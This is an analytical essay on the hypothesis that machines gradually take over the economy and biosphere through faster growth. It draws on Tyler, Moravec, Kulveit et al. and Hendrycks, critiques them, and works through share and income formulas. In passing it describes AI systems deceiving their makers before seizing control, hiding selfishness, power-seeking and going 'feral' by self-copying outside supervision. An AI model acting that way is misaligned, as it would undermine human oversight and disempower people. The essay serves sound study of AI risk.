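# Gradual machine takeover through economic growth: the argument, the evidence and the critics

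## What the argument claims

Gradual machine takeover is the hypothesis that machines will gradually come to hold most of the world's resources and do most of its productive work, without a revolt or a sudden seizure of power. The argument is that machines multiply and improve faster than people do, and both use the same energy and materials, so the share that goes to machines keeps rising. On this view, the process stops only when most of the bodies and brains doing productive work on Earth are designed rather than produced by natural selection.

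Tim Tyler, who writes about evolution and machine intelligence, made this case in a series of short video talks, chiefly *Measuring the Machine Takeover* (2009). He drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had described human culture as a genetic takeover, in which one carrier of inherited information replaces another. Academic writers on AI risk reached a similar view about fifteen years later. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states once these no longer depend on human work and thought. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a catastrophe triggered by one superintelligent system from one that builds up through many smaller disruptions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises these newer accounts for leaving out organised human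 resistance, and much of his criticism also applies to Tyler's version.

### Machines, phenotypes and shares

Tyler describes machines much as a biologist might describe animals. They have sensors, actuators (parts that turn information into action), processing and information storage, and they consume usable energy and give off heat. They cannot reproduce themselves, but people build them in huge numbers. This description fits a factory robot but not a brick. He asks whether every slab of concrete counts as engineered, since concrete is little more than reworked rock, and how to classify a wooden bookshelf, which someone designed but which is made of cellulose and lignin. To resolve these cases, he excludes structural material and counts only the parts that sense, process and act. This measure includes software through the hardware that stores and runs it.

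In biology, a phenotype is the body and behaviour that an organism's inherited information builds. In this argument, the word also covers machines, with blueprints and programs in the place of genes. An engineered phenotype is a body or device that somebody designed, rather than one that arose by natural selection. The category is wider than machines, since a human whose genome was made in a laboratory would have an engineered phenotype too. In a synopsis of his essay on the engineered future, Tyler accepts that such a future could begin from existing organisms, today's machines or some combination, but he expects the machine route to win.

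The machine share is the fraction of a total (mass, computing, energy, spending, income or tasks) that belongs to machines or goes to them. The total needs to be named every time because the share depends on it. Brain matter makes up less than 0.1% of the biosphere, according to *Ultimate Encephalization Quotient* (Tyler, 2009). If computers of equal weight replaced every brain on Earth, machines would do all the thinking, but their share of the biosphere's mass would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points.

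The growth gap is the growth rate of a machine quantity minus the growth rate of the matching human quantity. If the world's stock of robots grew by 10% a year and its human workforce by 1%, the gap would be nine percentage points. Displacement means that people lose work, income or resources to machines. Machines can become more numerous without displacing people. For example, a town can double its stock of washing machines without anyone there becoming poorer.

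### The argument in five steps

Tyler offers no numbered proof, but his talks yield one:

1. Machine quantities grow faster than the matching human quantities.
2. The growth gap persists, because engineers can redesign machines quickly and nobody can redesign human bodies at a comparable speed.
3. Machines and people draw on the same limited resources.
4. The machine share of those resources therefore rises until engineered phenotypes make up most of the productive total.
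5. Machines displace people on the way, first in the labour market and then more widely.

Each of these steps can fail while the others hold, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim about faster growth is the most directly measurable, but Tyler had no figures for it in 2009. He conceded that nature's sensors, processors, actuators and genes all outweighed their engineered counterparts, which does his argument little harm because a smaller quantity can still grow faster. His argument is weaker where it relies on Moravec's estimate that machine evolution runs about 10 million times faster than the DNA evolution before it. That estimate describes how fast designs change, not how fast the stock of machines grows. Manufacturers may release a new telephone model every year while the number of telephones in use stays flat. The growth gap therefore has to be measured separately for each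 quantity.

The claim that the gap will persist is the boldest step, because it is a forecast. The gap could close if people sped up their own redesign. Tyler expects ethical objections and distaste to hold back heritable genetic engineering for many generations, and he thinks gene therapy on existing bodies is too weak to matter. He also doubts that people and machines will merge. He thinks they will work together ever more closely, but that an observer will still be able to tell where the person ends and the machine begins. An unsigned essay, *takeover types*, includes among four possible futures one in which people engineer their own genomes fast enough that machines do not rapidly dwarf them. It rates this as tremendously unlikely in the long term because of technical problems with DNA as a storage medium. That reason applies to the very long run and leaves open what genetic engineering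 might do over a century or two. Tyler's reason covers that period, but it depends on public attitudes, which can change.

The gap could also close if machine progress slowed. In the talk *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, Tyler accepts that technology will meet diminishing returns as it nears physical limits, but says those limits still seem far away.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that reinforces the risks, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points to political mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, to countries that adopt the technology at different speeds, and to reactance, the psychologists' word for people's resistance to what they feel others are forcing on them. *Takeover types* leaves out any future in which humanity rejects technology, as unrealistic, but Jedlička's objection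 doesn't depend on such a future. Restrictions in some industries or some countries would lower the growth rate of machines, and the persistence premise is about growth rates. Tyler himself predicts, in the same talk on take-off, that people would slow progress down if it went too fast for them, and would insist on reviewing code that machines had written. They might slow it for other reasons too. Jedlička calls his historical comparisons mainly heuristic and doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, so his paper establishes only that the gap could narrow.

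Tyler observes that machines and people occupy one ecosystem and so compete for matter and energy. Such competition requires scarcity as well as a shared supply. In *Memetic Takeover*, Tyler says that genes and memes (units of inherited culture, which include the designs of machines) will compete, assuming that resources are limited. Even then, he allows that the growing side can reward those who help it, and he compares the beneficiaries to someone climbing a mountain path on a sinking island. According to one explanation in *takeover types*, a new kind of organism could also get established among older ones by first occupying niches they leave empty. Machines in deserts, in orbit or on the sea floor would take rather little that people currently use, although their builders would still need metals and energy from the shared supply.

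A gap alone does not guarantee that the machine share reaches a majority, because a shrinking gap can raise the share for decades and still leave it below half. Somebody must also keep allocating resources to machines. Tyler writes that society will decide what proportion machines receive, so the outcome depends on human choices, at least while people are still making them. The claim also covers only what is "productive", so forests and bacteria could remain as evolution made them while engineered devices did nearly all the work that anyone pays for. Tyler goes further than the five steps require, since he expects most existing organisms to disappear along with the biological technologies that engineering replaces.

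A rising machine share does not by itself imply that people will be displaced. In *Will Machines Take Our Jobs?*, Tyler argues that displacement happens when automation eliminates jobs faster than people can find new ones. In his account, machines first take over repetitive and unpleasant jobs, which frees people for other work. They then take over factory, warehouse, retail, cleaning and farming jobs, followed by driving and clerical work. People who lose their jobs move to ones that are harder to automate, until they can no longer keep up. Counting machines cannot settle this claim, because it depends on how quickly new human tasks appear. Tyler notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil disagrees and expects machines to supplement human abilities. Tyler also holds that redundant people would be in an unstable position even in a richer economy, though this depends on who owns the machines.

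Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment, which Tyler's talks do not. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth in absolute terms, perhaps more than before, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The machine share rises in both cases. Suppose an economy grows tenfold and the part of its output that goes to people falls from 90% to 30%. People then receive about 3.3 times as much as before. Whether this counts as displacement depends on whether one is concerned with people's share of output or their income.

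### How this differs from a sudden takeover

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk has described a different scenario, in which a system gains abilities quickly, perhaps deceives its makers for a time, and then seizes control. Jedlička traces this idea through Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 work and Nick Bostrom's 2014 work to scenarios published in the last two years.

In a 2009 talk on critics of the machine takeover, Tyler discusses the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had dismissed the ideas that somebody might build a "bad robot" by accident or on purpose. Tyler agrees about the accident, because people would have to make an enormous mistake to lose control that way. But he complains that the critics attack near-term disasters and neglect the longer-term possibility that machines spread because people love them and want more and more of them. In his account, this happens through ordinary business.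 Once robots are good enough, a firm whose workforce is 99% robots will probably be the most profitable kind, and if everyone runs such firms, robots tie up most of the available resources.

Tyler thinks that control over machines does not interrupt this process. In a companion talk, he considers the proposal to deny machines rights, votes and property. He thinks people will almost certainly do so, and that it will speed the growth in machine numbers, because people who feel in charge will build more. He says the machines would like this, but the reasoning works even if they have no such preference. Only measures that stop machines from doing useful work would hold their numbers back.

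He accepts that the transition could be violent, since human factions leading robot armies might fight over resources as the planet fills up. But the process does not depend on killing anyone. The human population might shrink, as he says it was already doing in Japan, and the gap between machine and human growth would then widen even if machines multiplied no faster than before.

Tyler doubts for separate reasons that there will be a sudden "take-off", the moment at which machines able to improve their own design are supposed to race ahead. He argues that self-improving systems already exist, and that companies are the obvious case. If Google produced the first machine intelligence to take off, he asks whether the take-off should be dated from 1996, the year he gives for the company's formation. He also sees no single human level for machines to cross. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening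 Now*, he points out that machines have been overtaking people one domain at a time for decades, and that a machine of "roughly human-level" ability would probably be far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Networks of people and machines design today's machines, and machines gradually take over the human part of that work. Tyler still expects extremely rapid progress and calls the prospect alarming. "Gradual" therefore means that there is no decisive moment, and only loosely that the change takes many years.

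The arguments for sudden and gradual takeover need different evidence. A sudden takeover depends on what one system, or a group of systems acting together, can do and would do. The gradual version depends on totals across a whole economy, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that it needs no coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. Showing that no existing machine could overthrow a government would therefore not weaken the gradual argument, and a single very capable system might still stage a coup even if machines' share of the economy had stopped rising. The distinction is less clear in practice. In Kasirzadeh's account, small disruptions wear down society's resilience, so a slow process can end in catastrophe. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a break in social life, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

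### Would 90% or 99% count?

If there is no single moment when machines seize power, it is hard to say when a takeover has happened. Tyler ends his talk by asking viewers whether they would agree that there had been a machine takeover if machines made up 90% of the mass in the biosphere, or if civilisation were 99% machine.

The two questions use different totals, so they are not a lower and a higher threshold on the same scale. The first total includes the machines and all living things, including trees and bacteria. The second leaves out wild nature, and what should be counted is unspecified. If concrete, steel and vehicles are weighed against human bodies, the engineered share of a modern city almost certainly exceeds 99% already, yet few people would say that machines have taken it over. Excluding structural material, as Tyler prefers, lowers the figure by an amount that depends on what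 counts as an actuator.

Machines' share of total mass is also a poor measure of their share of the thinking, and Tyler's talk on brain size gives a reason to expect it to become a worse one. Among animals, brain size grows roughly as body size raised to the power 0.66, so larger animals have proportionally smaller brains. By Tyler's figures, the brain makes up 2.3% of the body in a human and 0.01% in a blue whale. With that exponent, when a body is a thousand times heavier, the brain's share of it is only about a tenth as large. Tyler speculatively extends the pattern to the huge organisations of the future and predicts enormous artificial brains that are still tiny beside the sensors and actuators they direct. Machines could then do more than 90% of all processing long before they approached 90% of all mass.

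Using economic totals gives different results again. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of United States GDP at around 60%, and consumer spending at around 70%. Both figures suggest that the economy still runs mostly on human work and human wants. They measure slightly different things, though, because a person who lives off shares in a robot factory adds to consumer spending but not to labour income. The choice of measure also matters for the firm with a workforce of 99% robots, which is past Tyler's higher threshold if we count workers but has a machine share of zero if we count ownership and all its shareholders are people.

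## The evolutionary case for engineered bodies

Whichever total one chooses, proponents expect the machine share of it to keep rising until most bodies doing productive work are engineered. They argue from evolutionary theory that life has changed its carrier of inherited information before, that the change brought in new kinds of bodies, and that human culture has begun another such change.

### From Butler to the memetic takeover

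In 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines* that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2024 philosophy paper by Boudry and Friederich, objects that many early predictions of this kind assumed that evolution drives life towards ever greater perfection, with machines as the natural next stage. Natural selection has no such direction, so a modern version of the argument needs a mechanism to explain how machines would gain supremacy.

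In 1982, while trying to explain the origin of life, the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that clay crystals carried the first inherited information. He thought DNA was too elaborate to have formed unaided. In some crystals, flat layers are stacked in an arbitrary order, and he explains in *Life's Crystal Code* that this order can store information much as the sequence of bases does in DNA.

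The Origin of Life's *Genetic Takeover*, an essay on Tyler's website, describes how one genetic material could replace another. An organism's original genetic material directs the making of a second substance, which the organism passes on to its descendants. Variations in this substance begin to affect how well they survive. The organism does not depend on the second material at first, so errors in it are rarely fatal and natural selection can improve it. The second material can also direct the building of parts that the first could not. These parts replace the old ones roughly one at a time, until the original material has nothing left to do and disappears. Nothing has to translate the old code into the new one, because each new part only has to do the job of the part it replaces.

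The evidence for clay genes is poor. According to Darling, in *Cairns-Smith, Alexander Graham (1931–2016)*, biochemists seriously considered the theory but never widely accepted it. Tyler's collection of comments on the theory, The Origin of Life's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, includes the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who rejected it and found no convincing demonstration that clay crystals pass on their variations. In the same collection, the physicist Paul Davies considers the principle of genetic takeover sound whatever one thinks of clay. Davies may be right, but a principle without a confirmed case is weak support for a forecast. Many biologists do believe that RNA came before DNA, but those two molecules are close chemical relatives and one can serve as a template for the other, so that change was much less drastic than a switch from DNA to blueprints would be.

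Moravec applied the idea to the present. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, suggested that something much faster might completely replace evolution by DNA, random mutation and natural selection. His *Human Culture* (1989), which began as a talk at a 1987 workshop on artificial life, used Cairns-Smith's term for this replacement. It treats culture as the second genetic material. Brains built by DNA produce culture, people hand it down, and it directs the building of things that DNA does not encode, such as computers. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec says that the takeover will be complete once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, leaving human DNA "out of a job". Machines cannot do this yet, since no factory can turn ore into another factory without people.

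Tyler calls the process a memetic takeover and describes the history of culture as the removal of one bottleneck after another. Larger brains held more memes, farming fed more people to hold them, writing made copying more accurate, and printing made it faster. Most memes still spread only when a person agrees to copy them, and he expects superintelligent machines to remove that bottleneck too. He expects engineered bodies to replace evolved ones as part of the same process, because he sees no reason why the 20 amino acids that make up proteins should be the best possible building materials.

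He supports this with examples from technology. The typewriter owed very little to the pen but took over much of its work, and he compares today's networks of people and computers to the horse and cart, which was half organism and half machine. The examples show that a newcomer can take over a niche without descending from its previous occupant, but not that the previous occupant disappears. People still buy enormous numbers of pens, and typewriters have almost vanished.

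In Cairns-Smith's theory, unlike its modern version, both genetic materials sit inside one organism and reproduce together, so the second can't easily spread at the organism's expense. A machine's design is stored in a file or a factory, and it can spread whether or not its designers have children. The modern takeover would therefore be closer to competition between two populations than to a change within one line of descent.

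### Why designs change faster than bodies

The main advantage of a design is that people can edit it. An engineer who finds a fault can correct the design, and every later copy will include the correction, whereas an animal cannot pass on what it has learned through its genes. Engineers can also partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aircraft, which engineers design partly by trial and error and partly from an understanding of aerodynamics. This understanding lets them make large leaps, while evolution mostly proceeds through small variations.

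Evolution also cannot scrap a body plan and start again, because each intermediate form has to survive. The Origin of Life points out that wheels are very rare in nature, and that DNA is poorly suited to directing the production of carbon nanotubes because it mainly specifies proteins. Designers can also borrow from any source. A manufacturer can combine ideas from several competitors, whereas an animal inherits its genes from its parents. Only bacteria and similar microbes routinely combine genes from different sources in this way.

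Exact copying is a smaller advantage than it might seem. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate in complex cells of at most about one error per 10 billion base pairs copied. At that rate, copying a human genome of about 3 billion base pairs would produce fewer than one error on average. DNA already copies very faithfully, but it lacks a convenient way to make deliberate changes.

One weakness of engineered bodies, the difficulty of reading and editing DNA, has shrunk. The essay on Tyler's website complains that sequencing a single human genome took years. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu puts the cost of sequencing one below $1,000 and describes CRISPR, a technique for targeted gene editing. Tyler's essay also acknowledges that most modern storage media are large and wasteful compared with DNA. Living bodies have other strengths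 that machines lack: they heal, reproduce and grow from ordinary food. Engineered bodies are therefore better for particular purposes, and the case for their spread depends on how much of the world's productive work serves those purposes.

### Moravec's factor of ten million

Moravec's estimate that machines evolve about 10 million times faster than DNA-based life puts a number on the difference. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, compared the number of neurons in large nervous systems with the number of bits of memory in large computers. He lined up the dates at which each reached a similar count:

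| Neurons or bits | Nervous systems | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Wormlike animals, 570 million years ago | 1940 |
| 100,000 | First vertebrates, 470 million years ago | 1955 |
| A few million | Amphibians, 370 million years ago | 1965 |
| Several billion | Early primates, under 65 million years ago | 1995 |
| Tens of billions | Apes, 30 million years ago | 2000 |
| 100 billion | Humans, today | 2005 (his forecast) |

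Nervous systems took about 570 million years to grow as much as computers did in about 65, a ratio of 8.8 million to one. Moravec rounds this up to 10 million, saying that computers grew as much in a decade as nervous systems did in 100 million years.

Moravec reached the same figure in a different way in an essay for the website Edge. He estimates that the mass of the largest nervous systems doubled about every 15 million years, while the power of new personal computers had doubled every year since the mid-1990s, which gives a ratio of 15 million. With the 18-month doubling he reports for the 1980s, the ratio is 10 million.

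Moravec says that matching one bit to one neuron is arbitrary, but this doesn't undermine his comparison. If a neuron were worth 1,000 bits, computers would reach each level later but grow at the same rate. His choice of animals is more questionable. By his own account, dinosaurs had brains of several billion neurons when the first small mammals appeared, about 220 million years ago. If we use that date for the several-billion row, animals took 350 million years to reach that level and computers took 55, so the ratio falls to 6.4 million. The two histories are then less closely parallel, but the ratio's order of magnitude stays the same.

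The choice of trait makes a far larger difference. *Xenology*, a study of possible extraterrestrial life, compares physical power instead. It says that human tools took 1,000 years to progress from the axe and shovel to the Moon rocket, and that nature took 10 million to 100 million years to achieve a comparable increase. By that measure, technology is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, which is at most a hundredth of Moravec's figure. Neither figure measures the speed of evolution itself. Brain size rises only when a bigger brain is worth the food it uses, whereas computer makers were trying to increase memory all along.

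The 10 million is only a ratio between the growth rates of two design features, and more memory also does not guarantee more ability. In 1978, Moravec thought that computers fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of a million and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. In 2000, he still put personal computers a millionfold below the human brain and allowed another two or three decades. The two comparisons may involve different classes of computer, but his timetable had slipped. He also reported that only about ten thousand commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide, although computer memory had grown roughly a hundred-millionfold in sixty years.

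The argument does not depend on the exact figure. Whether the true factor is 10,000 or 10 million, natural selection will barely alter human bodies over the next century, while engineers will redesign machines many times. To keep up biologically, people will have to change themselves deliberately.

### Merger and enhancement

Some writers, the best known being Ray Kurzweil, expect people to do this by joining with their machines. The philosopher Mark C. Taylor, quoted in One Man and His Blog's *The next stage in human evolution?* (2023), thinks that whatever comes after humans will be neither simply organic nor simply mechanical. *Cyborgs r us* goes further and argues that we are already cyborgs, because our mental abilities have always depended on both our brains and the world as we have altered it.

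Tyler replies that what we see today is mostly "fyborgs", people who rely on devices that remain separate from their bodies. This is partly a dispute about words. Someone who cannot work without a laptop is a cyborg by the first standard and a fyborg by Tyler's, but the laptop is engineered on either view. Merging with machines also doesn't stop the machine share from rising. If a person's brain stays the same size while the computing attached to it doubles every few years, machines will soon do nearly all of that person's processing. Merger could change who benefits, however, since the human part might keep control of the resources that the machine part uses.

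Hsu objects on genetic grounds, writing that thousands of genetic variants each slightly affect cognitive ability and that improving all of them at once might raise it by about 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. He expects the editing of human embryos for intelligence to have begun by 2050. The people born this way would build better machines, which would help improve human DNA. He also thinks ethical concerns will slow work on machines once they reach human-level intelligence.

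The figure of 100 standard deviations is very speculative. It assumes that thousands of small effects would keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed. Timing is also a problem, because a person whose genes were edited in 2050 would start work as a researcher in about 2075. If computing power doubled only every two years, it would grow nearly 6,000-fold over those 25 years. Hsu accepts that machines may eventually surpass enhanced humans, and he expects ordinary people to lose their understanding of what is happening around them.

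Ethical concerns could slow either side. Tyler relies on distaste for human genetic engineering, and Hsu on reluctance to tinker with a machine that may be sentient, but Moravec expects few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in bondage. Nobody knows which of these reactions will be stronger.

Tyler's more basic reply is that the human body is a bad starting point. He says that mature technologies seldom resemble their precursors, as computers do not resemble abacuses, and he attributes the familiar picture of unmodified people in the far future to films, which have to use human actors. This is a good reason to expect the best engineered workers to be something other than improved humans. It is a weaker guide to what people will choose for themselves and their children, because people do not live or have children only to be productive.

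Hsu's objection, if correct, would defeat only the half of the thesis about a machine takeover. Most productive bodies in a world run by people with designed genomes would still be engineered, because those people also count as engineered.

### Machines that people choose to build

Tyler points out that machines have become numerous even though, unlike animals, they do not reproduce themselves and are made only when somebody pays for them. Maize also depends on people to sow it, and it covers a good part of the world's farmland. Machines' dependence on human demand therefore does not necessarily limit their numbers or make comparisons with evolution misleading.

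Demand affects which machines spread, and Moravec (1994) includes this in his forecast. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he imagines fully automated companies around 2050 that survive only by selling things human customers want. Human voters set the companies' taxes, and regulators write the law directly into their software. He also expects robots of the 2030s to design their own successors and to carry out instructions as broad as "make more robots". Machines could therefore take over design while people continued to decide which designs succeed.

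The objection changes the forecast but does not refute it. Machines will multiply as long as customers will pay for more of what they produce, and nobody has shown that this growth will stop before machines make up most productive bodies. But their numbers can also fall when customers stop buying, unless machines come to earn and spend money for themselves.

### Natural selection and selfish machines

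In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection will make machines dangerous as well as numerous. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and multiply better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three, because there are many different systems and developers copy the features of the successful ones. He expected advanced AI to become selfish and power-seeking, because natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour and competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective systems.

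Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. The conditions can be met whether selection is blind or directed by people, but Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to domestication, in which people control reproduction. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality just as people have bred dogs to fight.

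The disagreement is about whether market competition resembles selective breeding or natural selection in the wild. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. They concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft and is harder to understand, but they reply that breeders also worked for millennia without knowing how inheritance worked.

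That answer is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Darwin remarked in a passage Boudry and Friederich quote, people can select only for external and visible characters. Passengers can see that an airline's planes have crashed, but a customer may not be able to tell that an AI system is deceiving them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hid its selfishness would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't cover selfishness that arises in some other way, and they explicitly set aside the argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

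Their claim that people fully control the reproduction of AI is about who decides which systems to develop and release. It can remain true when AI systems do much of the programming, but it would be false if people approved decisions about development and release without understanding them.

Tyler's forecast does not depend on machines being selfish, and the example of domestication may even support it. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. Cattle and pigs became so numerous without seizing anything, because people found them useful and bred them. Tyler expects machines to multiply the same way. The comparison is also less alarming in one respect, because farm animals use vast amounts of land and feed but have no control over how the farm is run.

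### Crops, livestock and microbes

Domesticated species also raise a problem of definition. If their bodies count as engineered, then most non-human mammal biomass is already engineered. Farming brought this about without machines, and nobody would call it a machine takeover.

Tyler distinguishes the incremental improvement of existing organisms, including breeding and genetic engineering, from more radical redesign. By that standard, a dairy cow is an evolved animal that people have modified. Breeders increased her milk yield, but nobody designed her stomach, bones or cells. The same applies to most crops, including those that came from irradiating seeds and keeping the useful mutants. People chose the results in these cases but did not work out the changes in advance.

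Microbes are harder to classify. In 2014, the New Statesman reported on a synthetic yeast chromosome that worked as well as the natural one. Its makers saw it as a first step towards an entirely synthetic yeast. People would have written that yeast's genome, but they would have copied much of it from nature, and an evolved cell would first have to express it. It makes more sense to treat engineering as a matter of degree, with the cow near one end, a factory robot at the other and synthetic yeast in between.

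The prediction about engineered phenotypes is therefore easier to satisfy than the prediction about machines. Designed crops, microbes and perhaps people could one day do much of the world's productive work while DNA remained the main carrier of inherited information in living things. Boudry and Friederich suspect that the era of blind natural selection may be ending as intelligent agents increasingly direct evolution. The prediction about machines also depends on Tyler's claim that other materials will outcompete proteins and DNA. That claim rests on engineering judgement, and biotechnology could prove it wrong.

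## How a difference in growth rates becomes a share

The evolutionary case gives reasons to expect machines to grow faster than people, but no estimate of when they would hold half or nearly all of some total. To estimate that, we need only the machines' starting share and the difference between the two growth rates. The calculation works for any total in which machine and human quantities have the same unit, such as electricity use or the mass of working parts. Income needs a second formula, which can give the opposite answer.

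### From a growth gap to a machine share

Suppose that machines use M units of some resource and people use H units. The machine share is s = M/(M + H), so the ratio of the machine share to the human share, s/(1 − s), is simply M/H. If M and H each grow at a constant rate, this ratio grows at the difference between the two rates, which is the growth gap. With a starting share s₀ and a gap g, after t years:

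s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × e^(gt)

The rates are continuous, so growth compounds at every instant instead of once a year. A continuous rate of 10% adds about 10.5% over a year.

If machines start with a 20% share and the gap in growth rates is 10 percentage points a year, the ratio of their share to the rest begins at 20/80, or 0.25. Machines hold half the total when the ratio reaches 1, a fourfold increase that takes about 14 years (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 0.1). They reach a 90% share, a ratio of 9, after about 36 years, and a 99% share, a ratio of 99, after about 60.

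The share follows an S-shaped curve because its yearly rise equals g × s × (1 − s). In this example it rises by 1.6 percentage points a year at the start, 2.5 points at the halfway mark and only 0.1 points once machines hold 99%. Neither growth rate changes during this time, but someone who watched only the share might think a revolution had begun and then ended.

The formula depends on the gap between the growth rates, not on the rates themselves, so the same curve can describe either relative or absolute disempowerment. If people's quantity grows by 1% a year and the machine quantity by 11%, people have about 82% more after 60 years than at the start. With the same gap but a total that cannot grow, they have one-eightieth of what they started with.

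The dates depend on both inputs, as these examples show:

| Starting machine share | Growth gap (points a year) | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 14 | 36 | 60 |
| 20% | 5 | 28 | 72 | 120 |
| 20% | 2 | 69 | 179 | 299 |
| 1% | 10 | 46 | 68 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 69 | 91 | 115 |

When machines' starting share is small, dividing it by ten delays the date they reach any given share by only about 23 years, if the gap in growth rates is 10 percentage points. Disputes about what to count as a machine can change the starting share by a factor of ten or more, but they affect the forecast less than one might expect. Errors in the gap matter more, because halving the gap doubles the time machines take to reach any given share.

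Machines may never reach a majority share if the gap in growth rates shrinks over time. Suppose the gap starts at 10 percentage points and halves every ten years. Machines then take 47 years to reach half, and their share never passes about 51%. If the gap instead halves every five years, their share levels off at 34%.

How the gap shrinks also matters. Suppose it falls to a half of its starting value after ten years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30 and so on. The share then reaches 50% after 30 years and keeps rising towards 100%, though it takes 350 years to reach 90%. After 20 years this gap would be 3.3 points, compared with 2.5 points for the gap that halves every decade. With real data, it would be hard to tell which path the world was on.

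### Why a share of quantity is not a share of income

Machines could supply 90% of some service and bring their owners very little income. That income is the quantity of machine services multiplied by the price, which usually falls as the quantity rises. How far the price falls depends on how easily buyers can use machines in place of people.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily buyers switch between machine services and human work. If machine services become 1% cheaper relative to human work, buyers use about σ% more of them relative to human work. Conversely, to sell 1% more machine services relative to human work, their owners have to accept a relative price about 1/σ% lower. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, illustrate a low elasticity with food. When food was much scarcer, it was so expensive that people spent a larger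 part of their income on it, because other goods are a poor replacement for a meal. Factory goods replace handmade goods easily, so people spent a larger part of their income on factory goods as they became plentiful.

A 1% rise in the relative quantity of machines lowers their relative price by (1/σ)%, so the ratio of machine income to labour income changes by (1 − 1/σ)%, or ((σ − 1)/σ)%. If the relative quantity grows at a rate equal to the growth gap, the income ratio therefore grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the gap.

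Economists usually derive this result from a production function, a formula that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. In the version with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), σ stays the same however many machines or workers there are. Trammell and Korinek write it as

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital (here, machines) and L is labour, while A and B measure how productive each unit of capital and labour is. In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. The income shares are then (AK/Y)^ρ for machines and (BL/Y)^ρ for labour, so the ratio of the machine share to the labour share is (AK/BL)^ρ. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, in which the income shares are constant.

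We can now rework the example, with machines earning 20% of income at the start and the same 10-point gap in quantities. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses the value σ = 1.25 in a simulation of fast growth, and it makes a useful test case here. The income ratio then grows by only 2% a year, so machines take about 69 years to earn half of all income, compared with 14 years to make up half of the quantity. The table gives their income share at the dates when their share of the quantity reaches 50%, 90% and 99%:

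| Elasticity σ | Income share after 14 years | After 36 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 83% |
| 1.25 | 25% | 34% | 45% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.7% | 0.06% |

At σ = 0.5, machines supply 99% of the quantity after 60 years, but their abundance reduces their owners' share of income to less than a thousandth. The dividing line at σ = 1 is a standard result. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes a lemma that more AI capital lowers labour's share of income only if σ is above 1. In the same model, if other inputs stay fixed, wages fall only when σ is above about 3. When σ is between 1 and about 3, workers therefore receive higher pay but a smaller share of income.

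The income formula uses the gap between the growth rates of effective quantities, AK and BL, so it is harder to apply than the quantity formula. If workers become more productive as fast as machines accumulate, this gap is zero and the income shares stay constant, whatever σ is. Trammell and Korinek use this to explain why the capital share stayed at roughly one third in developed countries even though capital per worker kept growing. Counting robots and people would have suggested a large gap over the same period.

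### The Baumol effect

The same formula applies to the products people buy. Nordhaus gives the example of an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Productivity rises quickly in information and slowly in handicrafts, so information becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. If σ is below 1, the increase in purchases is too small to offset the lower price, and a growing share of spending goes to handicrafts. This shift in spending towards the activities with the slowest productivity growth, such as live entertainment, is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

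Suppose people divide their spending equally between the two products, and the price of information relative to handicrafts then falls to a tenth of its old level. At σ = 0.5, they buy about three times as much information per handicraft as before, but spend only 24% of their money on it. At σ = 2, they buy a hundred times as much per handicraft and spend 91% of their money on it.

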